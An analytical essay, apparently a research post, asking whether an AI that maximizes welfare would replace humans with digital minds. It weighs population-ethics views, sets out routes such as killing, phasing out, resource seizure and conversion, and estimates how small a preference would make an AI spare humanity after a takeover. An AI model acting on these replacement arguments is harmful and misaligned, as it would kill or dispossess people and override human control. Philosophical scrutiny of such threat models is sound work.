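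The philosopher Ralf Bader allows comparisons only between populations of equal size. This blocks Hong's chain, because each replacement adds nine beings. But an AI could replace each human with a single digital mind that had 100 times the welfare. The populations would then be the same size, and the digital one would presumably be better.

### Group prioritarianism

Hong's own solution is to apply priority to groups, so that welfare matters more when it goes to a group that has less of it. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare each per year, while a shopping mall in the same place would wipe out the bears and give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, but many people would think it worse to build the mall. Hong suggests that group priority explains this judgement, though one could instead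 say that biodiversity is valuable in itself.

He calls this view group prioritarianism. To calculate the value of a world, one adds up the welfare within each group, applies a concave function (one that rises less and less steeply) to each total, and adds the results. The more welfare digital minds already have in total, the less another unit for them is worth, even if it goes to a new mind.

Suppose humans receive a fraction *x* of all resources and digital minds are *r* times as efficient. If the concave function is a square root, the value of the world is

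*V* = √*x* + √(*r*(1 − *x*)).

At the optimum, a tiny transfer of resources adds as much value to one group's term as it takes from the other's. The rates of change must therefore be equal:

1/(2√*x*) = √*r*/(2√(1 − *x*)).

Squaring both sides and simplifying gives 1 − *x* = *rx*, so

*x* = 1/(1 + *r*).

With the efficiency ratio of 120 from the energy example, humans get about 0.8 per cent of resources. They get about 0.1 per cent if the ratio is 1,000 and about 0.01 per cent if it is 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise with this last share, but for other reasons.

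If the concave function is a logarithm, the value is

*V* = ln *x* + ln *r* + ln(1 − *x*).

The efficiency ratio now only adds a constant, so it doesn't change the best division. Humans get half of everything however efficient digital minds are. The same arithmetic applied earlier to an AI with logarithmic curves like those researchers fitted to GPT-4o's choices.

Other functions give very different answers. If one raises each group's welfare to a power *p* between 0 and 1, humans get *r* to the power −*p*/(1 − *p*) units of resources for every unit that digital minds get. With *r* at 1,000, the human share is:

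| Function applied to each group's welfare | Best human share |
|---|---|
| Power of 0.9 | About 10⁻²⁷ |
| Square root (power of 0.5) | 0.1% |
| Power of 0.1 | 32% |
| Logarithm | 50% |

A share of 10⁻²⁷ of the Sun's output would be less than half a watt, which is not enough to keep one person alive. Hong chose the square root because it is simple, and his argument for group prioritarianism doesn't show which function is correct. The argument gives a reason to leave humans something, but the amount could be anything from a large share of the universe to too little to matter.

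Even the square root protects humanity better than it protects individual humans. If the AI controlled only the resources that now support eight billion people, 0.1 per cent of them would support eight million, so humanity would survive but almost everyone would die. An AI with the resources of a galaxy could keep everyone alive on a much smaller fraction.

### What counts as a group

Group prioritarianism's protection of humans depends on counting humans and digital minds as separate groups. If they are one group, and its value is its total welfare, the view becomes the total view. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which favours replacement. Ordinary prioritarianism protects a human from a single utility monster, since the formula for two groups also applies to two individuals. It stops protecting her when the monster can be copied, because each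 copy starts at a low level of welfare, where gains count most.

Hong suggests that relevant groups often differ in some feature that explains large differences in welfare. In his example, being human or digital is such a feature, but having a surname that begins with K is not. This test is incomplete, and the group "people with exactly as much welfare as Bob" might pass it. Hong replies that we have to settle such cases partly by asking whether it would be better to give resources to Bob's group. An earlier draft, posted on the forum LessWrong under the initials FSH, expressed doubt that any set of principles could pick out the right groups.

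The draft and the final paper both defend the view, despite its lack of such principles, by comparing it to David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened. Lewis's theory relies on how similar possible worlds are to ours, and we judge their similarity partly by which of these statements we already believe. This is a fair defence of an unfinished theory, but a theory defended this way can't settle a dispute with anyone who regards humans and digital minds as one community, as an AI that is impartial in the sense of premise 2 might well do.

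The number of groups matters too. With a logarithm and 99 different groups of digital minds, humans would get 1 per cent instead of half. Hong considers a version of his chain in which every ten new minds form a new group, and replies that we couldn't really arrange this, because we would have to treat each group completely differently. That may be true of human institutions, but it is less convincing for an AI that designs minds, especially since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat.

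Creating groups also causes a problem in human societies. Suppose a population has 1,000 units of welfare. A government divides it into bald people and everyone else, then oppresses the bald people until they have 490 units and the others have 500. The square root of total welfare was about 31.6 when there was one group, but the square roots for the two groups add up to about 44.5. The view therefore implies that the oppression made the world much better, although it lowered total welfare and helped nobody.

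Hong calls this ridiculous and prevents it by adding the principle that populations containing different groups are incomparable. Oppression then can't improve the world by creating a group, though he admits that it can't make the world worse in this way either. A weaker principle that also considered total welfare could condemn the oppression, but considering total welfare might also favour replacement.

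The strong principle gives odd answers about replacement. Humanity already exists, so Hong considers three possible futures: humans remain alone, they share the world with digital minds, or they go extinct and leave the digital minds everything. The last two contain the same groups, because humanity has existed in both, and with a suitable concave function sharing is better. The first contains different groups, so it is incomparable with the other two. An AI that can share the world therefore has a reason to do so instead of letting humans die out. But if it were convinced that sharing would fail, the theory would give it no way to judge whether replacing humans was worse than leaving them alone.

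### Past lives and large populations

Hong accepts that a group's past welfare affects its present claims. If ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, one of their descendants might have a weaker claim to a chocolate bar than an equally happy person from a less fortunate group. He considers this an advantage of the view because it helps explain why people might owe reparations to a group that is no longer oppressed.

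It could be bad for humans, who have a long past when digital minds have none. Let *H* be humanity's past welfare, as a fraction of what all the remaining resources would yield if humans received them. With the square root, the best human share becomes

*x* = (1 − *rH*)/(1 + *r*),

or zero if the result is negative. With *r* at 1,000, humans get nothing if their past welfare is more than a thousandth of what they could still have. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If their lives were about as good as future human lives would be, humanity's share would be zero unless the remaining resources could support more than 100 trillion further lives. A civilization that spread across the galaxy could easily pass that threshold, but one that stayed on Earth might not.

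Group prioritarianism also has difficulty with very large groups whose members are badly off. In a case Hong calls Neglect the Masses, a few royals have fabulous lives while an astronomical number of people have lives barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the masses or create one more royal with a merely acceptable life. Hong says that group prioritarianism favours creating the royal if its function is concave enough.

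The square root and the logarithm are not concave enough to give Hong's result. Suppose the royals have 10,000 units of welfare in total, the masses have a trillion and the new royal would have 10. With the square root, doubling the masses' welfare adds over 400,000 to the value of the world, while creating the royal adds 0.05. A function with a ceiling, such as 1 − 1/*W* for a group with welfare *W*, does give the result.

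But using the square root still gives too little weight to the masses in less extreme choices. Creating the royal would be about as good as giving the masses 100,000 units of welfare, enough to double the welfare of 100,000 of them. This is difficult to accept in a theory originally motivated by concern for disadvantaged groups.

Hong considers measuring each group's welfare with a variable-value view, so that an enormous number of poor lives no longer makes a group count as well off. He also considers accepting the result, because humans are the few in comparison with insects. Insects might have a claim to everything we have if the masses always came first, and humans would lose everything to the first super-beneficiaries if the few always did. Hong regards his view as a reasonable middle position, but his defence of it assumes that humans should survive. That assumption is legitimate for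 his purpose of finding out what a welfarist case for human survival would look like, but the defence gives an AI without that commitment little reason to adopt the theory.

### Valuing variety

A more recent proposal doesn't need to divide beings into groups. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote as part of joint work with Tarsney, responds to the fact that most theories favour endless copies of the single best life. A newsletter version traces this to two widely accepted principles: an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, and only levels of welfare matter, not who has them. In his reply to comments, MacAskill explains that on the new view a life's value also depends on how many similar lives or experiences there already are, so near-duplicates add less and less value.

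Valuing variety of experience would stop an AI from filling the universe with one blissful experience, and it might give human lives some value because they differ from the most efficient digital ones. But the value belongs to the type of experience, so if an AI could give digital minds experiences very similar to ours using fewer resources, it could have that variety without keeping any biological humans.

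### Counting only suffering

An AI might instead care only about suffering, not happiness. Such an AI would not want to fill the universe with blissful minds, so the argument's reason for replacing humans would not apply. Humans would still not be safe, because nearly every human life contains some suffering and the AI would not weigh any happiness against it. If a woman had forty good years and one bad toothache, the AI would count only the toothache.

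Replacing her with ten digital minds that never suffered would therefore be an improvement, but so would replacing her with nothing. If each unit of resources spent on humans produces some suffering and an empty world contains none, the best human share is zero, which is another corner solution. If the digital minds suffered as well, the AI would also see removing them as an improvement.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss less extreme views on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating bad lives but no comparable reason to create good ones. On such views, it may be right to require large sacrifices from existing humans to prevent enormous suffering among digital minds. On a related view, the future as a whole must contain more happiness than suffering, so an AI might create many super-beneficiaries to compensate for miserable lives elsewhere.

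Variety may also appeal less to someone concerned mainly with suffering. A critic of *The Saturation View* with this concern warns in *The Reified Referent* that valuing variety could widen the range of good and bad experiences at the expense of stability and perhaps tranquillity.

An AI that counted only suffering might keep humans while they helped prevent suffering elsewhere, for example by caring for sick animals. Once it could do that work itself, it would have no reason to keep them, though it would still prefer to remove them painlessly.

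## From a better world to removing the people in this one

The fact that a town might be better off with a hospital in place of a row of houses doesn't by itself entitle the council to knock the houses down, especially with people still inside. The replacement argument has a similar gap. Its first four premises give the AI a ranking of outcomes that places a world of digital minds above the present one. To act on that ranking, the AI also needs premise 5, that nothing forbids removing those who already exist.

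Total utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever has the best results, so if a world without humans would be better, they have a reason to bring it about. But they also have to count the effects of the transition. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process by which people disappear, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Someone can be horrified by the process but indifferent to the state. According to Torres, most philosophers who think the world would be better without humans still oppose using violence to bring that about. One of them, David Benatar, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but rejects a "killing-extinction".

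### Four routes

An AI could replace people in at least four ways, and each needs a different moral claim to support it.

| Route | What happens to people alive today | What would have to be true for it to be permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | They die early, perhaps painlessly | Enough welfare for others can justify killing someone who wants to live |
| Phasing out | They live out their lives but have few children or none | Possible future humans have no claim to be born, and making the living the last generation does not wrong them |
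| Taking over resources | They lose land, energy or work, and may not survive | People's claim to what they live on gives way when others could use it better |
| Converting | They become digital minds | The digital mind is the same person, or keeps whatever matters in survival, and the person agrees |

Phasing out humanity could mean that people freely decide to have no children, or that an AI secretly makes them infertile. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so the species dies out over 120 years. Torres would see nothing bad in this if the superintelligence used good arguments and coerced nobody. But a mind that can persuade eight billion people with good arguments could probably also do it with bad ones, and those people might not be able to tell the difference.

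Taking over resources need not involve killing people. In the energy example, each person's share of the economy uses 2,400 watts, of which food accounts for about 100. If the AI left people only their food, it could use the remaining 2,300 watts to run 115 of the 120 digital minds. Killing the person would free enough power for only five more. Life without heating, medicine or transport would be miserable, and many people would die. *The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes a harsher version in which an AI with utilitarian goals more or less ignores humans and uses up resources until they starve.

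Conversion removes nobody if the digital mind is the same person and she has agreed to the change. If the digital mind is only a good likeness, conversion amounts to killing her and making something that remembers being her. Even a successful conversion might not satisfy an AI that maximizes welfare. A converted human would presumably still get bored and envy her neighbours, and the AI could run a better-designed mind on the same hardware, so the argument for replacing her would apply again.

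Under some definitions of humanity, an AI could kill all eight billion of us without causing human extinction. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and that other philosophers count non-biological descendants as human.

### Singer's replaceable animals

Philosophers debated the replacement of farm animals long before they applied the idea to AI. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a happy pig and raises another that is just as happy and would not otherwise have lived. If only the total amount of pleasure counts, the second pig makes up for the loss of the first. The utilitarian Peter Singer took this reasoning seriously. In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2015) quotes Singer's comparison of sentient beings to receptacles for something valuable, where breaking one does not matter if another can hold the contents and nothing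 spills.

Singer tried to exempt beings who are aware of themselves as existing over time and have plans for their future. An animal that lives from moment to moment loses only future pleasures when it dies, and another animal can have those instead. A woman halfway through training as a nurse also loses the chance to become one, and her wish isn't fulfilled if someone else qualifies in her place.

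Whether the exemption protects her from digital minds depends on how much a newcomer's satisfied wishes are worth. Her plans make it worse for the AI to kill her, but if each satisfied wish adds value to the world, a thousand digital minds with ambitions of their own can still outweigh her, especially if they want more things than she does and want them more strongly.

Singer considered blocking this by treating a preference as a kind of debt. Creating a being with a preference adds a debit to the moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. However many satisfied beings the AI creates, they never build up a credit that could outweigh the nurse's death. But nobody gets everything they want, so every new life leaves some debt, and this view implies that it would be better to create no one. An AI that kept this ledger would have no reason to build happy minds or to kill anyone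 for their sake, but it would have some reason to discourage people from having children.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Singer wanted to keep people out of the replacement argument. Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, puts them back in without asking anyone to kill them. His Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once humans can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives than ours, and support them more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave them the resources. The argument has four parts:

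1. Humans will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, such as consciousness, creativity and the ability to love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
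4. Resources are finite, and would support better lives if people spent them on artificial creatures.

Shiller assumes the first two without much defence. The third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the main moral claim in his argument. He derives it from a principle that is harder to reject: people should not benefit themselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. His example is climate change. Enriching ourselves by causing it seems wrong, as in Hong's case of the exploited environment, even though many of the victims would not otherwise have been born.

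Shiller asks why people who must not make the future worse should be free not to make it better. One answer is that polluters do harm, while people who decline to help only allow a worse outcome. Shiller considers this distinction highly suspect. Another answer is that lowering someone's welfare is worse than failing to raise it. But when our choices determine who will exist, we are choosing between different groups of people at different levels of welfare, rather than raising or lowering any particular person's. A rule against choosing the lower level is then hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing the higher one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if benefits didn't count as well.

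This is a problem for anyone who condemns pollution for its effect on future people. Strong person-affecting views avoid it only by giving up that objection to pollution. Shiller also considers the reply that we must not make the future worse than its present course but need not make it better. He answers that there may be no present course to compare against when the future depends so heavily on what we choose. That seems fair when a species is choosing its own successors. It is less convincing for an AI that could leave people alone, because the AI can predict fairly well that most of them would then go on having children.

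Shiller compares his proposal to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller sees no reason to reject it for being made of silicon. Balistreri (2024) objects in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* that the principle demands too much of parents, whose own interests also matter. He prefers a rule that parents should have good reason to expect their child to have a good life. Parents can meet that rule by having a human child, even if an artificial one would be happier.

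But Balistreri also worries that if machines take most jobs and important positions, a human child may no longer have the prospect of a satisfying life. His more modest rule would then favour artificial children too. An AI could create this situation by taking over the economy, and then truthfully advise people not to have children.

### Shiller's objections and replies

A possible objection is that human imperfections give life depth, since success means little without the risk of failure. Shiller agrees that some imperfections may do this, but thinks it would be extraordinary luck if humans had exactly the right ones. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that the children will appreciate being solvent later. If struggle is good for a mind, a designer could build in the best amount of it, including insecurity and bad luck in love.

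Shiller expects it to be easier to build a good mind from scratch than to repair a human body, which nobody designed for repair. Even if medicine could remove our failings, which might seem to make it unnecessary to replace us, we would still need food, space and property, so artificial creatures would be more efficient.

The last objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humanity has been very bad for natural variety. If the species is worth preserving for its own sake, he thinks a token number of people in small communities would be enough. Billions of others who might have been born would still never exist.

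Shiller accepts that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks the most natural ones to reject are that we can create artificial minds and recognize them as minds, that nothing valuable about us is irreplaceable, and that we owe much to future generations.

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich reaches a similar conclusion from human wickedness. He argues that evolution left people with a preference for their own kin and group that leads to abuse, racism and murder, and that education can only partly correct this. He concludes that humans should build machines that keep our intelligence without our cruelty, and then bring about our own extinction. His argument depends on how we treat others, so it would still apply if digital minds turned out to be no happier than we are.

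### Would an AI keep Shiller's limits?

Shiller says his thesis does not justify forcing extinction on anyone or call for anyone's suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to do this or it would only be "the good and decent thing", and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to parents.

These limits make sense for people who are deciding what to give up. A woman who lets a homeless family have her spare room is being generous, but a stranger who breaks in and gives them the room is not being generous on her behalf, even if the family benefits just as much. Shiller's four premises don't include this distinction. He rules out force separately, when he explains how not to read his proposal, so an AI could accept all four premises without ruling out force.

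His principle does require that losses "to ourselves" be comparatively small. An AI might take "ourselves" to mean itself, and then human losses would not count towards the limit at all. If it did count them, it would compare them with the benefits to every later generation. Shiller says the reasons for replacement grow stronger if the better world lasts forever. Almost any loss to one generation, even killing it, would be small compared with a benefit that large.

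But the AI should compare killing people with waiting for them to die naturally, not with letting humanity continue forever. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, with one unit of welfare in each, and the energy that supports her could give digital minds 120 units a year. By killing her now, the AI gains

40 × 120 − 40 = 4,760

units over waiting. After those 40 years, the two plans give the same result. Killing her is therefore the better plan unless her death is bad enough in itself to cancel 4,760 units, which is 119 times the welfare she has left. In general, if digital minds are *r* times as efficient as humans, her death must be at least *r* − 1 times as bad as the loss of her remaining welfare for waiting to be as good.

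An AI with a strong enough aversion to killing would choose the gradual extinction that Shiller describes. An AI that added up welfare and had no such aversion would not wait for people to die out. Shiller's reasons for replacement apply in both cases, so the restraint has to come from something else, such as the kind of respect for people's wishes that Carlsmith and Christiano describe.

Phasing out humans has drawbacks too. Torres notes that people who knew they were the last might lose interest in much of what gives their lives value, and that Benatar would consider allowing some extra births to make the end less miserable. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such descendants could make our lives more meaningful, partly by ensuring that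 human-like lives continue after we die. Some people would find that comforting, while others would feel that their own family had ended.

### Knutsson's two cases

Shiller avoids the question of whether it would be right to kill everyone and replace them, but Knutsson asks it directly. In the case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings, who might be sentient machines. This would increase total future welfare, possibly by only a little. According to traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, the killing would be right if no other option had better results.

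In Suboptimal Paradise, the world has become a paradise where nobody suffers, so replacing its inhabitants could not be an act of mercy. Someone can replace them with beings who have slightly more welfare in total, and traditional utilitarianism again implies that this would be right. Knutsson traces the objection to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who in 1984 described a "Replacement Argument" against total utilitarianism in which the newcomers are no happier than the people they replace.

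Knutsson uses these cases to compare traditional utilitarianism with negative utilitarianism, on which the only goal is to minimize suffering. He does not offer them as a refutation of the traditional theory. Critics have often rejected negative utilitarianism because it seems to imply that one should painlessly destroy the world, and many of them favour a more traditional form. Knutsson argues that the traditional theory has implications at least as bad, so these critics need a different reason to prefer it. He expects a similar result for prioritarianism.

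He finds killing to create happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. People put down injured animals, and police shoot attackers, to prevent something worse. It seems much less acceptable to kill somebody so that a new person can enjoy life. If he is right, an AI that accepted Dietrich's case against humanity might find violence easier to justify than one that accepted Shiller's, because it could see itself as defending our victims.

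Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice. Knutsson agrees that they have strong tactical reasons to compromise with others, and that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI may well be best by traditional utilitarian standards. But he can imagine an agent becoming confident enough in an AI to use it to kill everyone. Many of the tactical reasons would be weaker for an AI that already controlled the world, since it would have less to fear from people it had antagonized.

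A subtler reply is that utilitarians do more good if they train themselves never to consider such killing. Knutsson answers that this leaves the killing right in principle, and that the best habits differ from one agent to another. If it ever makes sense to stop and calculate, it does when the whole future is at stake. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö avoids the killing by imagining that humans step down in favour of wiser beings, until space is full of blissful robots. Knutsson notes that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing people to bring this about.

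### Rights against killing

Most people would say that the killing in Suboptimal Earth is wrong because people have a right not to be killed. Deontological theories treat this right as a constraint, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others. Chappell points out that utilitarianism is incompatible with fundamental rights against being sacrificed for the greater good, so an AI that accepted such rights would already have given up the view that only results matter.

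A right not to be killed rules out the first route, and it rules out conversion if the process destroys a person who hasn't agreed to it. It gives less protection against an AI that takes over resources. It may forbid the AI from cutting off a hospital's power, but it doesn't entitle anyone to 2,400 watts, so people would also need property rights or a right to a decent share. Nor does it rule out phasing people out. Secretly sterilizing people would violate their rights over their own bodies, but persuading them to have no children might violate no rights.

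Contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, provides a broader defence. People alive now could reject principles that let an AI starve them, sterilize them or copy their minds by force. But Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on living people, they could not reasonably reject a principle allowing it. On this view, all four routes are wrong when the AI forces them on people, but it is not wrong for humanity to go extinct peacefully by choice.

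Many people who accept moral constraints on killing also think those constraints give way when enough is at stake. Some estimates of the number of digital people the universe could support run to 10⁵⁸, but the AI could create most of them without killing anyone. It could use the rest of the universe now and wait about a century for the resources that humans occupy, so only the welfare lost by waiting counts in favour of killing.

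### People as containers of value

Singer's talk of receptacles suggests a different complaint, that welfarists don't care about people, only about the welfare inside them. Chappell thinks this is true of some utilitarians. He imagines one who relieves Bob's agony to reduce the pain in the universe, without caring that this is good for Bob. A welfarist can instead say that pain is bad because it is bad for the person who feels it.

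Even then, she might treat people as interchangeable. Chappell's example is Connie, who has two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a serious moral mistake. He proposes that each person's welfare matters separately, so there are as many things of ultimate value as there are people. Connie should then feel torn, because she has a distinct and equally strong reason to save each person.

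The philosopher Seth Lazar found it hard to make sense of the view Chappell was attacking. In a passage quoted in Chappell's *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Lazar argues that total welfare is just everyone's individual welfare taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake and the parts only as a means. An example from Chappell's earlier paper makes the view easier to understand. He doesn't mind whether he gets a massage on his left foot or his right, if both would be equally pleasant. Each pleasure is part of what he wants, but he has no separate attachment to either. A utilitarian could treat people that way, but Chappell thinks she shouldn't.

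Chappell's view would improve how an AI feels about people, but it might not change what the AI does to them. On the island, the AI would have a separate reason to keep each of the ten people alive. But if it counts possible beings, it would also have a separate reason to create each of the thousand digital minds, so it could feel terrible about the ten and still choose the thousand. A reader of an earlier blog post by Chappell (2009) pointed out that people can be replaceable without being mere receptacles, and Chappell agreed. The reader's example was a utilitarian who thinks it matters that people have good experiences, but not which people have them.

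So once the charge about containers is answered in Chappell's way, it does not stop any of the four routes. His discussion of death is more useful. He says utilitarians can count death as bad in itself when it interrupts someone's plans and projects, which would explain why we should not kill a person to replace her with a slightly happier one. This protects people from killing when the gain is slight. In the example of the woman with 40 years left, the gain is 119 times the welfare she loses, so interrupting her plans would have to be at least as bad as that gain is good to protect her. Counting interruption as bad also gives the AI a reason not to take the resources that people's projects depend on. But it gives no protection against phasing out, because a child who is never born has no plans to interrupt. Conversion might not interrupt anything either, if the digital nurse can finish her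 training.

### Keeping what already exists

People often refuse to exchange one valuable thing for a better one. A village may love its crooked old church and turn down an architect's offer to replace it with a finer one. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He describes how we can value a thing beyond the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to us. He also considers the idea that we should accept some things as given.

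If the things worth keeping are individual people, Cohen's bias counts against killing them, starving them or destroying them during conversion. It doesn't count against phasing humans out, because everyone alive now would live a full life. To avoid that as well, the AI would have to value humanity itself or human ways of life. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and that singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes would all end with us. The University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), a lecture outline that compares this kind of view with Cohen's, says that a conservative disposition strongly supports concern for our successors' survival.

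This is the only one of the three defences that could count against all four routes. It might even count against conversion that people freely chose, if their bodily way of life is part of what is worth keeping. But its force depends on exactly what the AI wants to preserve. If the AI values singing and friendship, digital minds could continue both, and if it values the human species, Shiller's small communities might be enough to preserve that.

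The answer also depends on how strong the bias toward existing things is. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how much the truth in conservatism should count when it conflicts with other truths. A mild preference for existing things would stop us from replacing the old church with a slightly better one, but it probably wouldn't stop us from replacing ten people with a thousand happy minds.

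Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about what justifies it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions of conservatism, and argues that the third avoids problems with the other two. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) finds four possible justifications in Cohen, criticizes three, and develops the other into a more modest view on which only one type of value gives a direct reason for conservation. An AI could accept that view without being convinced that humans have that type of value.

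Cohen's bias favours whatever already exists, so once an AI had built some happy minds, it would have the same reason to keep them as to keep people.

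## Whether humans would keep a small share

An AI could see nothing wrong with removing people and still not bother to do it, because people take up so little room. Premise 6 rules this out by assuming that the AI has no other value that would lead it to reserve a share for humans. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, since the share could be so small that even a faint preference for keeping people would be enough to justify it.

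### The price of a planet

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit and lose only that fraction of the energy. A simpler design would leave open the whole ring that Earth's sunlight passes through in a year, and would lose about 4 parts in 100,000.

People could also survive on much less than a planet's worth of sunlight. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

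All these fractions shrink if the AI can leave the solar system. The last column of the table assumes, in round numbers, that it can reach a billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars like the Sun.

| What the AI leaves for humans | Share of the Sun's output | Share of a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Energy at today's rate of use | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
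| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The whole Sun | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A whole galaxy | Not possible | 10⁻⁹ |

### How much an AI would have to care

Suppose the AI scores each outcome on two scales that run from 0 to 1. Human survival scores 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. Total welfare scores 1 if digital minds get every available resource. The AI gives survival a weight of *w* and welfare a weight of 1 − *w*. If humans cost a fraction *f* of all resources, and we ignore the little welfare they produce, sparing them is better when

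*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) > 1 − *w*.

This simplifies to *w* > *f*/(1 + *f*), which is almost exactly *w* > *f* when *f* is tiny. So the AI spares humans if the weight it gives their survival is larger than the share of resources they use.

If the AI has only the Sun to use, a weight of one trillionth is not enough to leave Earth its sunlight, which is 450 times more than a trillionth of the Sun's output. That trillionth would be enough to feed everyone and supply energy at today's rate, so the AI might move people to a habitat that needs less energy and take the planet apart. Once the AI can reach more than 450 stars like the Sun, the same weight is enough to leave Earth its sunlight. With a billion galaxies, it is enough to leave humans the whole Sun, though not a whole galaxy.

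An AI that cares only about total welfare has a *w* of zero, so it would not accept even a tiny loss of total welfare to keep humans, however many galaxies it controls.

Whether one trillionth is enough to save people also depends on how the AI compares its two values, human survival and happy digital lives. Suppose it thinks human survival is worth as much as a trillion happy digital lives, and no more. Earth's sunlight could run about nine quadrillion digital minds at 20 watts each, so the AI would take the sunlight. It would do so even if it owned another billion galaxies, because Earth's sunlight would still be just as useful. A faint preference therefore saves people only if the AI gives them a share of its resources, which grows with its wealth, and not if it assigns their survival a fixed value. Christiano measures kindness as a share, by how much of its resources an agent would spend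 on it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had a fixed value in mind, and imagined an AI that would pay a dollar for your survival. A dollar wouldn't buy air or food in an economy that is rapidly taking Earth apart, because both would be expensive manufactured goods.

### The cost of waiting

For an AI that can reach other galaxies, the sunlight humans need is the smallest part of what it would give up by sparing them. Earth matters most at the beginning, when all the factories are there and the fastest way to build more might ruin the climate. In the discussion beneath Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year, and that it would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources in total. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a similar estimate of probably less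 than a month's delay and a loss of well under a billionth of what the AIs will eventually have.

Delay costs something because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that an AI would lose everything by waiting ten billion years, and that it loses resources at a steady rate until then. A month's delay then costs

1 ÷ (12 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²,

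or eight parts in a trillion. An AI that gave human survival a weight of one trillionth would wait less than four days. At one billionth, it would wait ten years.

This fits a remark Christiano made to Soares when they were discussing whether an AI might destroy people's bodies but store their brains as data and run them later. Christiano thought this possibility mattered if the AI's kindness was around one trillionth, but at one billionth, he said, "I don't even think the humans have to die."

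Competition could make an AI lose much more by waiting. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' head start hardly changes the total resources the AIs will end up with, but it could give one of them a much larger share. If a month's delay would lose an AI a tenth of its resources to a rival, it would have to put about a tenth of its weight on human survival to accept the delay. An impartial AI has less reason to race than most, because it doesn't mind who creates the happy minds, but it would still want to beat a rival that planned to fill the galaxies with something else.

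Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people early. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build a second, and he thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them all. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author, replied in the discussion that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, using an amount of energy that is not large compared with what people's own bodies use. If so, guarding against a second superintelligence would add little to the resources needed to spare people, at least once the first one is firmly in control.

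### Where a trillionth might come from

Christiano finds it odd to be confident that an AI would care too little about humans to give them a trillionth of its resources. The same share of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would also spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A mind with many untidy preferences has many chances to end up with a little concern for whoever is around. Training would do little to remove a preference so weak that it hardly ever affects what the AI does.

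Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak agents what they want, in precisely the right way. But he doubted that a small preference for helping them would lead the AI to spend a small share of its resources this way. As in his example of five dollars for the fish, the resources may go to something the giver likes better than granting others' wishes. This is a serious objection to Christiano's argument, because the threshold calculation assumes that only keeping people alive would satisfy the preference.

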